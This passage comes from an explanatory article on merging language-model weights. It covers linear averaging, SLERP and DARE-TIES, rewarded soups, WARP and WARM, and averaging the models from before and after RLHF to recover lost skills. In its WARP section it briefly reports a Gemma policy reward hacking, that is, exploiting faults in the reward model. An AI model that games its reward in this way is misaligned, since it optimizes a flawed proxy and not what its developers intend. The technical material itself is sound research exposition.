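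Giving both models the same row before averaging fixes this, since (1 − λ)e + λe = e for any λ. In *Meta-Llama-3-8B-InitializedEmbeds*, chargoddard provides the Llama 3 base model with the special-token rows copied from the Instruct version. MergeKit can do the same during a merge. By default it averages the rows of any token that both models have, but it also has a setting that makes every model use one model's row, which the documentation for Arcee's *mergekit* illustrates with Llama 3's chat markers. Unsloth's remedy, setting the untrained rows to the mean of the trained ones, prevents numerical errors in fine-tuning but is less suitable for merging, because the average would still dilute what the tuned model had learned.

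Comparing the lengths of the chat markers' rows with those of ordinary tokens can reveal such tokens in another model. Unsloth warns that rows meant to be zero may be stored as values around 10⁻²³, so a test for exact zeros can miss them. The merged model should also take its chat template, the pattern for laying out a conversation, from the tuned model.

### Step 3: Combine the weights

#### Linear averaging

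The simplest rule is the weighted average already described. In pseudocode:

```
earlier = load("model-before-tuning")
later   = load("model-after-tuning")
lam     = 0.5

# use the tuned rows for chat markers the earlier model never learned
for table in [input_embeddings, output_layer]:
    for token in untrained_chat_markers:
        earlier[table][token] = later[table][token]

for name in later:
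    require shape(earlier[name]) == shape(later[name])
    merged[name] = (1 - lam) * earlier[name] + lam * later[name]

save(merged, tokenizer = later, chat_template = later)
```

In MergeKit, the user lists the two models, their shares and the merge method in a short text file, and the program merges them. It loads only the matrices needed for the current operation, so it can run on a laptop without a graphics processor, according to Goddard and colleagues. A sensible first test is to build the mixtures at λ = 0 and λ = 1, which should behave like the two original models. If the two are swapped, λ is the share of the other model.

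#### SLERP

Spherical linear interpolation (SLERP) follows an arc between two sets of weights instead of a straight line. It treats each weight matrix as one long list of numbers, a for the earlier model and b for the later one, and first finds the angle Ω between them:

cos Ω = (a · b) / (‖a‖ · ‖b‖)

It then combines them using

SLERP(λ) = [sin((1 − λ)Ω) / sin Ω] · a + [sin(λΩ) / sin Ω] · b

Spherical interpolation is meant to preserve the length of the weight vectors. If weight vectors a and b have length 1 and are at right angles, their linear average has a length of only about 0.71, because a straight line between two points on a circle passes inside it. The midpoint of the arc between them still has length 1.

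A tuned model's weights usually point in nearly the same direction as its base's, so SLERP usually differs little from linear averaging. At λ = 0.5, both coefficients in the SLERP formula equal 1 / (2 cos(Ω/2)), so the result is the linear average multiplied by 1 / cos(Ω/2). For an angle of 5°, this lengthens the average by about 0.1%. The code described in FusionBench's *Merge Large Language Models using SLERP* switches to linear averaging when the cosine exceeds 0.9995 (an angle below about 1.8°), because dividing by a very small sin Ω is numerically unstable.

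SLERP makes more difference when applied to the changes that training made instead of to the weights themselves. In *Is heterogeneous model soup tasty?*, Motyka, Walkowiak and colleagues (2025) did this with pairs of models they had trained from the same Polish SFT model using different preference methods. The merged models didn't function until the team switched to linear averaging for the normalization weights, which keep the scale of a network's internal signals steady. Part of the reason may be that alignment had left most of these weights unchanged, and SLERP uses the angle between two sets of changes, which is undefined when both are zero. This version of SLERP also requires the two models to have a common ancestor, and it can't merge a tuned model with that ancestor because the ancestor's own change is zero.

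#### DARE-TIES

DARE-TIES also works with changes, and people developed its two components for merging several tuned models at once. Its steps are:

1. Subtract the base model's weights from each tuned model's to get a list of changes.
2. Drop each change at random with probability p, and multiply the survivors by 1/(1 − p). This is DARE, short for "drop and rescale".
3. For each weight, find the sign (positive or negative) with the larger total among the surviving changes, and discard the changes with the opposite sign. This comes from a method called TIES, which on its own drops the smallest changes instead of random ones.
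4. Combine what remains, scale it by λ and add it to the base model's weights.

With p = 0.5, a change of 0.02 becomes either 0 or 0.04 with equal probability, so its expected value is still 0.02. *Model Merging in Production* (tianpan.co, 2026) reports that models keep their performance when DARE drops 90–99% of the changes. DARE drops them to reduce conflicts between different models' changes.

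With one tuned model and its own base there is only one list of changes, so nothing collides and the third step does nothing. The expected result of the other steps is the linear average. What DARE-TIES adds is random error, with a standard deviation for each weight of

λ · |change| · √(p / (1 − p))

At p = 0.5 the error is as large as the scaled change itself, and at p = 0.9 it is three times as large. Much of it cancels out across millions of weights, but there is no obvious reason to introduce it when softening a single model.

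### How much the combining rule matters

Hu and colleagues tried all three rules on Gemma-3-12B. At λ = 0.5, the results on MMLU-Pro were:

| Rule | Accuracy (%) | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 44.0 | 0.266 |
| SLERP | 44.1 | 0.265 |
| DARE-TIES | 43.3 | 0.282 |

Linear averaging and SLERP give nearly the same results, as expected from the geometry. DARE-TIES is slightly worse on both measures, though Hu and colleagues didn't search for its best settings. The best and worst rules differ in ECE by 0.017. Moving λ from 0.3 to 0.7 with SLERP raised ECE by about ten times that much, from 0.173 to 0.352, and raised the IFEval score by 20 points. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro changed by less than a point over that range, so neither the merging rule nor λ matters much for that measure.

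The rules agreed less on IFEval in some of the other models. On Qwen2.5-7B, linear mixtures scored more than 20 points below SLERP mixtures at λ = 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8, but the two were within 2 points of each other at 0.5 and 0.9. On Qwen2.5-3B, linear mixtures were 13 points behind at 0.6 and 18 behind at 0.7, but slightly ahead at 0.8. On Llama-3.1-8B, DARE-TIES scored 28.8% at λ = 0.1 and SLERP only 14.4%. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro differed by less than half a point in all these comparisons. Hu and colleagues don't explain the gaps. The Qwen gaps appear and disappear abruptly as λ changes, which shouldn't happen with two such similar rules, so a fault in building or testing the mixtures may have caused them. The Llama gap shrank fairly steadily as λ rose and may be a real effect of the rule.

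The AIME'25 results also suggest that λ matters more than the merging rule, although Wu and colleagues present them as evidence that simple interpolation beats more elaborate methods. Their linear mixture of the Instruct and Thinking models scored 80.5% at λ = 0.8, while SLERP, TIES and DARE all scored between 61% and 63%. But at λ = 0.5 the linear mixture scored 62.5%, no better than the others. It came out ahead because Wu and colleagues tried several values of λ for it and only one setting for each of the other methods.

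The merging rule can matter more when the two models have learned different specialities. Goddard and colleagues merged Llama-2-7B's chat model with Meditron-7B, a medical model trained from the same base. On MMLU, a general knowledge exam, the linear merge scored 48.4%, SLERP 48.0%, TIES 45.0% and DARE-TIES 41.2%, while the chat model alone scored 46.4%. TIES and DARE-TIES are designed to prevent interference but still did worse than plain averaging, though these are single merges and different settings might have narrowed the gap. Linear averaging is a sensible default for merging a tuned model with the model it was tuned from, and testing values of λ is a better use of time than testing other merging rules.

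## Averaging models trained on different rewards

RLHF trains a model towards a single score, but people want several things from an answer, and some of them conflict. A summary that covers more of an article also has more chances to get something wrong. In standard RLHF, the developer decides before training how to weigh completeness against accuracy, and every user gets the same compromise. With rewarded soups, which Rame and colleagues introduced in 2023, the developer can make that choice after training. The developer trains one model for each reward, then averages their weights in whatever proportions suit the user.

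### One training run for every compromise

The established alternative is multi-objective reinforcement learning. Say R₁ scores a summary for completeness and R₂ scores it for factual accuracy. The developer combines them into one reward,

R_μ = (1 − μ) · R₁ + μ · R₂

and trains a model on that. At μ = 0.5 the two count equally, and at μ = 0.9 accuracy counts nine times as much as completeness. Each value of μ needs its own training run, and a small change in preferences can call for a quite different model. Covering two rewards in steps of 0.1 takes 11 runs. Three rewards take 66 runs, and four take 286.

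Rewarded soups replaces most of this training with arithmetic:

1. Take one starting model, normally the SFT model, and train a separate copy of it on each of the N rewards. This gives N sets of weights, θ₁ to θ_N.
2. Mix them as λ₁ · θ₁ + … + λ_N · θ_N, where no share is negative and the shares add up to 1. Build mixtures for many different sets of shares.
3. Score the mixtures on a sample of prompts according to the user's preferences, and keep the best one.

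Four rewards now require four training runs. If the user's preferences change later, only each model's share of the average has to change. With two rewards, the mixture is still (1 − λ) · θ₁ + λ · θ₂, but both models have now been trained on a reward, so λ only sets the relative weight of the two rewards.

### The two hypotheses and the lemma

Rame and colleagues state openly that the method rests on two working hypotheses. The first extends linear mode connectivity from accuracy to rewards. For every reward R_k and every set of shares,

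R_k(Σ λ_i · θ_i) ≥ Σ λ_i · R_k(θ_i)

On every reward, an averaged model should therefore score at least the weighted average of the scores of the models it combines, which is the same low standard as before.

The second hypothesis is much stronger. It holds that the mixtures cover the whole Pareto front, so that for every model θ on the front there are shares λ with

R_k(Σ λ_i · θ_i) = R_k(θ) for every reward k

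The front here consists of the best models the same training procedure could reach, since nobody knows the true front for a real task.

Lemma 1 follows from the second hypothesis. Suppose that the user's own reward is a weighted sum of the trained ones,

R_user = Σ μ_i · R_i

with weights that are not negative and add up to 1. Then some mixture Σ λ_i · θ_i is optimal for that user. The proof is short. Take the best possible model for R_user, and for simplicity let every weight be positive. If another model beat it on one reward without losing on any other, that model would have a higher weighted sum, which is a contradiction. The best model is therefore on the Pareto front, and by the hypothesis some mixture earns exactly the same rewards.

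The lemma applies only when the user's reward is a weighted sum of the trained rewards. It doesn't cover an editor who rejects any summary with a factual error, however complete, or someone who cares about tone when neither reward measures it. In image captioning, mixtures improved on several measures that weren't weighted sums of the trained rewards, but the lemma doesn't guarantee this.

The lemma also doesn't give the best value of λ. If both rewards fall off evenly in every direction from their best weights, but R₁ falls three times as steeply as R₂, a user who values them equally does best with a 0.75 share of θ₁. In the captioning experiments, setting λ equal to the user's μ came close to the best choice, as did picking λ on held-out examples.

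An appendix by Rame and colleagues gives some idea of how far the second hypothesis can fail by treating each reward as a quadratic function of the weights. Suppose each of two models scores 1 on its own reward and 0 on the other's. Their equal average then scores 0.75 on both, well above the 0.5 expected from linear interpolation between their scores. If changing any weight lowers one reward at most twice as much as the other, no model can average more than about 0.78 over the two rewards, so the mixture is nearly optimal. If the ratio can be as high as ten, the limit rises to about 0.92, and averaging may fall well short of the best possible model because it uses the same λ for every weight, although the best compromise may differ between weights.

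### Summaries from LLaMA-7B

For their main language experiments, Rame and colleagues started from LLaMA-7B after SFT on Alpaca. In each run, they used LoRA to train it to write one-sentence summaries, either of Reuters news articles or of Reddit posts. One reward model favoured completeness and the other factual accuracy.

On both datasets, the mixtures scored above the straight line between the two specialists, as the first hypothesis requires. To test the second, the team also trained models on several weighted sums of the rewards and compared their front with that of the mixtures by hypervolume. They measured hypervolume as the area between a front and an ideal point, so lower is better.

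| Summaries of | Rewarded soups | Multi-objective training | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 0.367 | 0.340 | Multi-objective training |
| Reddit posts | 1.176 | 1.186 | Rewarded soups |

Multi-objective training was better on news by about 8%, while rewarded soups was better on Reddit by less than 1%. The advantage of rewarded soups is therefore that it needed only two training runs to get about as good a range of compromises.

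These figures come from the same reward models that guided the training, so they don't show whether people would prefer the summaries. To check whether averaging had damaged the writing, the team measured perplexity, which is how poorly another language model predicts a text. The mixtures' perplexity was between that of the two specialists. The method also still worked when training on the news task was twice as long.

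Results on other tasks suggest that the choice of rewards matters more. When the rewards were two similar measures of image quality, mixtures of image generators beat multi-objective training. They did worse when the team added a reward that tended to fall as image quality rose. In captioning, multi-objective training did better when one of the two rewards was METEOR, a measure that conflicted with the others. Rame and colleagues expect the method to work less well when rewards directly oppose each other, because training may then push the models too far apart to average.

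### Why this doesn't lead back to the base model

A rewarded soup moves between tuned models. Writing the mixture in terms of the starting weights makes this plain:

Σ λ_i · θ_i = θ_start + Σ λ_i · (θ_i − θ_start)

The shares of the specialists add up to 1, which leaves none for the starting model. Some of the specialists' changes may fully or partly cancel out, so a mixture can be closer to the starting model than the specialists are. But the user can't control that closeness separately from the balance between rewards.

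The starting model is also not the base model. In the summarization experiments, it had already gone through SFT on Alpaca, the dataset that harmed calibration most in Zhu and colleagues' study. Changing the proportions of the completeness and accuracy models probably wouldn't undo that harm, so the average also has to include an earlier model.

### WARP and the return towards the start

A later method, *WARP* ("weight averaged rewarded policies"; Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024), does include the SFT model in the average. It combines several independently trained models, as in rewarded soups, and then interpolates the result back towards their starting point, as in WiSE-FT. "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model in training.

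#### Measuring how far a model has moved

WARP's purpose is to earn more reward for a given amount of drift from the SFT model. The measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which also appears in the RLHF penalty:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) · ln[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

where the sum runs over all possible answers y to a prompt x. It is the average, over answers that the tuned model π gives, of the logarithm of how much more likely π is than the reference to give that answer. If the two models agree completely, it is zero.

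Take the earlier example of two answers that the SFT model gives equally often. If tuning raises the favoured answer to 73%, the KL divergence is

0.73 · ln(0.73/0.5) + 0.27 · ln(0.27/0.5) ≈ 0.11

If tuning makes the favoured answer almost certain, the divergence for a single choice is about 0.69. The logarithms add up over the tokens of an answer, so the divergence for a long answer can reach the tens or hundreds.

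The same example suggests why moving the tuned model's weights partway back toward the base model's can be worthwhile. If averaging weights acts like averaging scores, a mixture at λ = 0.5 gives the favoured answer 62% of the time. It keeps 53% of the gain in reward, but its KL divergence is only 0.03, or 27% of the tuned model's.

#### The three steps

Each round of WARP starts from one set of weights, θ_start, which in the first round is the SFT model.

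1. **Train several policies separately.** Each run uses RLHF with a KL penalty, but the penalty's reference is a moving average of the policy's own weights. After each training step, θ_ref becomes 0.99 · θ_ref + 0.01 · θ_policy.
2. **Merge the policies.** SLERP combines the changes that each run made to θ_start, giving θ_merged.
3. **Interpolate towards the start.** The new model is (1 − λ) · θ_start + λ · θ_merged. At λ = 0.3, it becomes θ_start for the next round.

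The moving reference loosens the penalty during training. The starting weights' direct share of the average falls to 37% after 100 steps and below 1% after 500, while a first-round run lasts 9,000 steps. The penalty therefore limits sudden changes more than the total distance from the starting weights. Ramé and colleagues also argue that a moving average is often a better model than the latest weights, so the policy benefits from imitating it.

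SLERP matters in the second step because the runs' changes to the weights were nearly at right angles to each other, even though the runs differed only in the order of their prompts. SLERP raised the reward more than linear averaging did, but also led to a slightly higher KL divergence. Linear averaging mainly reduced the divergence.

The third step interpolates between the weights of the merged model and an earlier checkpoint, which is the SFT model at least in the first round. Ramé and colleagues partly prove that this should preserve a larger share of the reward gain than of the KL divergence. If a first-order Taylor approximation holds, the interpolated model's KL divergence is at most λ times that of the merged model. Based on their plots, they assume that its reward is at least as high as a linear interpolation between the two models' rewards. In their measurements, KL divergence rose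 almost in proportion to λ, while reward rose quickly at first and then more slowly, so most of the benefit at intermediate values of λ came from the shape of the reward curve.

#### What happened with Gemma

Ramé and colleagues tested the method on Google's Gemma 7B, training it on conversation prompts. Ordinary RLHF, with the SFT model as a fixed reference, levelled off at a reward of about −0.62 when β was 0.1 and about −0.46 when β was 0.01 (less negative is better). With no penalty, the KL divergence from the SFT model reached 200 after about 1,000 steps as the policy learned to exploit faults in the reward model, which is known as reward hacking. A policy with the moving reference matched the β = 0.01 run at low divergence and went on to higher rewards.

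Merging two such policies and interpolating towards the SFT model gave higher reward than either training run at the same divergence. Longer training helped even at low divergence, as long as λ was smaller afterwards. Merging more policies, up to five, raised the reward at a given divergence further.

When the team interpolated a single policy towards its starting weights, without first merging it with another, the gain in reward was much smaller than with merged policies. Averaging four checkpoints from the same run, at 6,000 to 9,000 steps, didn't make up for the lack of a second policy. Someone with only one tuned model can therefore expect less from interpolation than the curves for merged policies suggest.

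Repeating the procedure improved the trade-off again, though by less each time. The best λ for starting the second round depended on how much drift the team would accept. Starting at 0.3 gave better results below a KL divergence of 65, and 0.5 was better above it.

The reward model is less reliable at high divergence, so the team also compared the models' answers with those of two open models from Mistral. An answer scored 0.5 if it was slightly better than the Mistral model's, 1 if better and 1.5 if much better. Ties scored zero, and worse answers received negative scores.

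| Model | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B 1.1, Google's own release | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| One policy with the moving reference | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, one round | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, two rounds | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| WARP, three rounds | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, five rounds | 0.24 | 0.17 |

The single policy did about as well as Google's release, and merging improved the results further, though the improvement stopped after the third round. The best average score, 0.26, is only about half the score for "slightly better". Merging also took more training, since three rounds with two policies each come to 46,000 policy-training steps, compared with 9,000 for a single first-round run.

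After three rounds, the WARP model also beat Gemma 7B 1.1, Google's release, on all six reported benchmarks. It scored 66.8% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, compared with 55.6% for Gemma 7B 1.1. On MMLU, a general knowledge exam, its score was only slightly higher, at 57.6% compared with 56.4%. These are good results for a training method, but they don't measure recovery, because Google's release is a different tuned model and the comparison doesn't include the SFT model that WARP started from. The higher scores could come from skills that WARP preserved or from better training.

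WARP did not eliminate RLHF's bias towards long answers. Reward models often favour length, and answers from WARP's third round were longer than those from its first at the same KL divergence. To shorten them, the team used a method similar to a rewarded soup, merging a policy trained with a small length penalty with one trained without it. The merged policy wrote shorter answers and improved the trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

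WARP's first starting point is the SFT model, so it can move the weights back only as far as that model. A model with a low KL divergence from the SFT model still behaves like it, including in any respect in which the SFT model is worse than the base.

### Averaging in the post-training of released models

Google has since used these ideas in Gemma 3, a released family of models. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) states that the reinforcement-learning stage builds on improved versions of several methods, including WARP and WARM. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) apply averaging to the reward model instead of the policy. They fine-tune several reward models and average their weights to make reward hacking harder. The Gemma team says it trained against averaged reward models of this kind, using human feedback. The report's account of instruction tuning doesn't give the proportions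 used in averaging or specify the improvements.

In Hu and colleagues' tests, the tuned 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 was far worse calibrated than its base, so whatever averaging the Gemma team did during post-training didn't keep the final model calibrated. This isn't surprising if the averaging, like WARP, moved the weights back only towards an SFT model. WARP's objective also doesn't include calibration.

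*From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a language model that a company runs on its own servers, made by merging three experts with SLERP in two stages. The experts were trained from one SFT checkpoint, each with its own reward, and specialized in instruction following, function calling (having the model operate other software) and general requests. An earlier attempt to train on instruction following and function calling together consistently made instruction following worse, as the model optimized for other rewards and followed strict constraints less closely. This supports training separately and merging afterwards, although the joint training mixed different kinds of examples in each batch and didn't use a weighted sum of rewards for every answer.

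Cohere made expert merging a core part of training its Command A model. According to *Command A* (2025), separate teams can each build an expert in their own field, and the merged model stays close to the experts' level in several fields at once. Cohere's researchers also report that an expert may get worse at everything outside its field, and that merging it with the original base model can recover a significant proportion of what it lost while keeping the new skill.

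## Recovering skills lost in RLHF

Cohere's experience suggests that averaging can repair skills damaged by specialized training, but doesn't show whether it works better than other methods. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) averaged the weights from before and after RLHF and compared the resulting models with those produced by most of the standard methods for preventing forgetting. In nearly every comparison, averaging preserved more skill at the same reward.

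### What RLHF did to OpenLLaMA-3B

Most of the experiments used OpenLLaMA-3B, a base model with 3 billion parameters. The team chose it because its training data are public and one of the rival methods needs them. They first trained it with SFT on ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. They later averaged the RLHF model with this SFT model rather than with the base model, so averaging could restore only what RLHF had removed. Their measure of the alignment tax also covers only losses from RLHF, because it compares the RLHF model with the SFT model.

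For RLHF, the experiments mainly used rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which is simpler than most reinforcement learning. In each of ten rounds, the language model generated 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts from a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model selected the best answer to each prompt, and the team fine-tuned the language model on those answers. The next round started from the updated model.

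The tests covered three kinds of skill. Question answering used ARC, RACE and PIQA, scored by accuracy. Reading comprehension used SQuAD and DROP. Translation was from French to English, scored by BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

Translation and reading got steadily worse as the reward rose. Judging by the plots, translation lost more than 20 BLEU points, and the reading score fell from about 17 to about 11. Question answering improved at first and then declined, but stayed within about one percentage point. Reading and translation were also among the skills InstructGPT had lost.

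The reading scores were low even before RLHF, possibly in part because of how F1 works. F1 combines precision (the share of the answer's words that are in the reference) with recall (the share of the reference's words that are in the answer). If the reference is a single word and the model gives it inside an 11-word sentence, recall is 100% but precision is 9%, so F1 is 17%. A model that learns to answer in fuller sentences can therefore lose F1 without understanding the passage any less. Lin and colleagues don't separate the effect of longer answers from that of worse comprehension, so some of the F1 that averaging recovered may have come from shorter answers.

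A more recent experiment shows how much scoring can matter. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, using DPO with an added SFT term, and tested it on three tasks involving financial filings. Partway through training, accuracy at extracting details from a filing seemed to have fallen to 62%, but it was 99% when the scoring accepted equivalent forms, such as "1" for "Item 1".

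Other losses were real. By the end of training, accuracy at sorting queries into five categories had dropped by 30 points, averaged over eight runs. Accuracy at writing structured commands for other software fell by 3.5 points, and at extraction by only about half a point. Yuan didn't try averaging, and the training changed only a small set of added weights in one small model. But the results show that the alignment tax on a fairly recent model can still be heavy for one task and almost zero for another, whereas averaging uses a single value of λ for all tasks.

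### Averaging against its rivals

Lin and colleagues compared averaging with these methods:

| Method | How it limits forgetting | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | Uses a checkpoint from before the end of RLHF | After 2, 4, 6 or 8 of the 10 rounds |
| L1 penalty | Penalizes the sum of the absolute changes in the weights | Five strengths |
| L2 penalty | Penalizes the straight-line distance from the SFT weights | Five strengths |
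| LoRA | Trains only a small set of added weights | Several sizes |
| Distillation | Penalizes changes in the model's outputs from those of the SFT model | Three strengths |
| KL penalty | Penalizes KL divergence from the SFT model | 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 |
| Replay | Mixes pretraining text into the RLHF data | 0.25 to 4 times as much text as RLHF data |

Averaging and the first five methods all reduced the alignment tax but lost some reward. Averaging had a better Pareto front than nearly all of the others. The comparison was reasonably fair, because the team trained the other models from the same SFT checkpoint on the best answers collected during the original run. Averaging was also easier to tune, since trying a new value of λ doesn't require another training run.

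#### The KL penalty

In tests with PPO (proximal policy optimization), the reinforcement-learning algorithm that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a larger KL penalty prevented some of the forgetting, but averaging gave a much better trade-off.

This is a little surprising because, in the idealized calculation earlier, mixing at λ had the same effect as training with a penalty of β/λ, so the two methods should have reached the same combinations of reward and skill. Either averaging does something a penalty can't, or PPO with a penalty falls well short of the ideal solution. The second is probably at least part of the explanation, since the PPO runs were unstable, and with a penalty below 0.05 the model collapsed before reaching its highest reward. The team ran the final settings three times and kept the best models.

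Penalties have also improved since. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, penalize distance from two models at once: the SFT model π₀ and the current version of the policy, π_t. They prove that this is the same as a single penalty towards a blend of the two,

π_ref(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x)^α · π_t(y|x)^(1 − α)

where α is the SFT model's share. The blend multiplies probabilities together, as averaging two models' scores does, but it acts throughout training and moves as the policy improves. On a helpfulness task, another language model preferred the answers from two versions of this method to those from standard PPO in 59% and 60% of comparisons. He and colleagues didn't test weight averaging, so its advantage over the older penalty may not extend to this one.

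#### Replaying the pretraining data

Ouyang and colleagues used replay for InstructGPT, adding pretraining text during RLHF to reduce the loss of skills. Replay seems to have an advantage over averaging because it gives the model extra data. Lin and colleagues tested it by adding up to four times as much pretraining text to their 400 million tokens of RLHF data. Replay did better than averaging on reading comprehension, but worse on question answering and translation.

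They attribute this to the size of the original training set. Even the largest replay sample, 1.6 billion tokens, is about 0.13% of the 1.2 trillion pretraining tokens. (The paper gives 0.03%, which is correct for 400 million tokens.) A random sample that small may contain very little French. A developer who knew that translation mattered could replay more French text, but this protects only the skills that someone thinks of in advance. Averaging doesn't require anyone to choose which skills to protect, because the SFT weights already reflect what the model learned before RLHF. People who can download a model's weights but not its training data can also use it.

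### The feature-diversity theorem

To explain why averaging worked, Lin and colleagues analysed a simple classifier that adds up votes from features. When it sorts pictures of animals, for example, one feature might be the animal's shape and another its texture. Each feature votes for the right class with probability 1 − p, and otherwise for a class picked at random.

Suppose that there are two tasks and a separate model for each. Each model uses n features, and n_o of these are common to both. The benefit of averaging, ξ, is the gain in accuracy over each task's own model, averaged over the two tasks. In the first of two extreme cases, the tasks have exactly the same classes. In the second they have no classes in common, so the features one model uses for its own classes contribute nothing to the other task, and ξ is zero. Proposition 5.1 gives the difference between the two cases:

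ξ₁ − ξ₂ = F_p(√2 · (1 − p) · n / √(n + n_o)) − F_p((1 − p) · √n)

The function F_p converts the strength of the combined vote into accuracy, and a stronger vote always gives higher accuracy. The first term is the averaged model's accuracy, and the second is a single model's.

Take n = 9 and p = 0.5. A single model's vote has a strength of 0.5 · √9 = 1.5. If the two models share no features, the strength after averaging is

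√2 · 0.5 · 9 / √9 ≈ 2.12

With only two classes to choose between, F_p turns 1.5 into an accuracy of 95.8% and 2.12 into 99.3%. Averaging has combined 18 separate votes instead of nine, so a few wrong ones matter less. If the models share all nine features, the strength is

√2 · 0.5 · 9 / √18 = 1.5

and there is no gain, because counting the same nine votes twice adds no information. The formula for squared error in *Diverse Weight Averaging* led to a similar conclusion: averaging helps most when the models make different mistakes.

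Between these extremes, the formula seems to overestimate the averaged model's strength. It counts a shared feature twice, which matches averaging the two models' outputs. But under the paper's own definition of weight averaging, a shared feature has double weight both in the layer that selects features and in the layer that classifies them, so it counts four times. The total then depends too heavily on the few shared features. With three of the nine features shared, the formula gives a strength of 1.84, but counting shared features four times gives only 1.55, barely better than a single model.

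The theorem's assumptions are also very different from the conditions in RLHF. It uses a one-layer classifier with independent votes rather than a 26-layer transformer, and it's hard to say what it would mean for translation and helpfulness to have the same classes. An SFT model and its RLHF version probably share most of their features, and the theorem predicts the smallest gain in that case. It also predicts no loss from averaging models for unrelated tasks, but in the experiments averaging usually lowered reward somewhat.

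The theorem is more useful for predicting which layers benefit most from averaging. The early layers of a network tend to represent basic features, such as the meanings of individual words, and many tasks need the same ones. Translating a sentence and giving a helpful answer share more features in these layers than near the output. Lin and colleagues therefore expected averaging to help most in the early layers.

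### Averaging one part of the network at a time

To test this, they divided OpenLLaMA's 26 layers into an input part (layers 1 to 8), a middle part (9 to 17) and an output part (18 to 26). They then averaged the weights of one part with those of the SFT model and left the other two parts of the RLHF model unchanged. Averaging the input part improved both the reading score and the reward. Results were similar for models trained with PPO and DPO.

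This result matches the theorem's prediction, but another explanation is possible. RLHF may have changed the early layers in ways that harmed reading without increasing the reward. Undoing those changes would help whether or not the two models used different features.

#### Heterogeneous Model Averaging

If the parts respond differently, a single λ for the whole network is unlikely to be the best choice. Heterogeneous Model Averaging (HMA, or Adaptive Model Averaging in an earlier version of the paper) divides the network into K blocks and gives each its own share λ_k of the RLHF model. It looks for the shares that solve

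maximize E[r(x, y)] over λ₁, …, λ_K

subject to (λ₁ + … + λ_K) / K = λ, with every λ_k between 0 and 1

where the mixed model writes the answers y. For three blocks with λ = 0.4, the shares could be 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, or 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3. Fixing their average is essential. Without that condition, the search could raise every share towards 1 to collect more reward, which would bring back the RLHF model and its losses.

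Solving this problem directly would take another round of reinforcement learning, so Lin and colleagues use a shortcut:

1. Run RLHF as usual and have the resulting model answer prompts from its training set.
2. Take the 5,000 answers with the highest rewards and sample about 2,000 of them.
3. Adjust the K shares, and nothing else, so that the mixed model gives these answers as high a probability as possible.

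Anyone who implements the method should watch for a likely mistake in the formula that the paper gives for the third step:

λ_k = λ · a_k / (a₁ + … + a_K)

Here the a's are positive numbers that the search adjusts. These shares add up to λ, but their average should equal λ. With three blocks and λ = 0.3, the average share would be only 0.1. Multiplying each share by K, the number of blocks, corrects this. The paper doesn't make clear whether its results came from the formula with or without this correction.

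HMA with three blocks gave a better trade-off between reward and skill than uniform averaging, whether the team had used rejection sampling, PPO or DPO. Six or nine blocks also beat uniform averaging but did slightly worse than three. At the same average share, using more blocks raised the reward and lowered the reading score.

Lin and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the reward. The search does not take reading or translation into account, and its only constraint is that the average share of the RLHF model stays fixed. This protects those skills only crudely, because the same share may do little harm in one layer and a lot in another. With more blocks, the search has more ways to put the RLHF weights where they raise the reward most, even if other skills get worse.

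The team also tried AdaMerging, an existing method that uses examples of a task to choose a separate share for every layer. When they gave it reading-comprehension examples, the merged model did poorly at common-sense questions. A developer using this method to protect a wide range of skills would need examples of all of them.

### Zephyr and the recommended ratio of 0.2

Lin and colleagues also applied HMA to two larger models, Zephyr-7B-β and Zephyr-7B-Gemma. Hugging Face trained the first by applying DPO to an SFT version of Mistral-7B, and the second is a similar model built on Google's Gemma-7B. They measured helpfulness by the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 judges a model's answers against GPT-4's own.

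| Measure | Zephyr-7B-β | Zephyr-7B-β with HMA | Zephyr-7B-Gemma | Zephyr-7B-Gemma with HMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate (%) | 8.10 | 9.32 | 11.3 | 11.5 |
| Reading (F1) | 37.47 | 38.93 | 41.15 | 42.45 |
| Common sense (%) | 66.34 | 66.55 | 66.3 | 66.4 |
| Translation (BLEU) | 36.55 | 37.23 | 38.09 | 38.71 |

HMA raised all eight scores, but the gains are small. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so the first model's 1.22-point increase in win rate is equivalent to about ten more wins. The table has no results for uniform averaging or for the SFT models, so it can't show how much the separate shares contributed or whether the mixtures were better than both of the models they combine.

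These mixtures used an average ratio, α, of 0.2, which the paper recommends for both uniform averaging and HMA. The formula multiplies the SFT weights by 1 − α and the RLHF weights by α, so α is the same as λ. An appendix confirms that the interpolation starts from the model after instruction tuning and ends at the model after RLHF. The recommended mixture is therefore 80% SFT model and 20% RLHF model, even though the aim is to soften the RLHF model slightly.

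Lin and colleagues report that this ratio consistently reduced the tax without hurting alignment performance. That is surprising when the RLHF model contributes only one-fifth of the average, and it's hard to reconcile with their broader finding that averaging lowers reward somewhat. The WARP experiments provide some support, since reward rose fastest at low values of λ. Still, anyone who uses this setting should also test λ = 0.8, which is what 0.2 would mean if the experiments had used the opposite convention.

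### Later comparisons

*Online Merging Optimizers for Boosting Rewards and Mitigating Tax in Alignment* (2024), by some of the developers of Qwen, confirms that interpolating between the SFT and RLHF models reduces the tax, but finds that it also lowers the reward. The paper proposes merging during training instead. At every step, the optimizer combines the RLHF update with the change that SFT made to the base model, which steers training in the direction SFT took. In tests on Qwen and LLaMA models with 1.8 to 8 billion parameters, this raised the reward and reduced the tax, with better overall results on 14 benchmarks. However, the developer has to choose the balance before training, as with a KL penalty.

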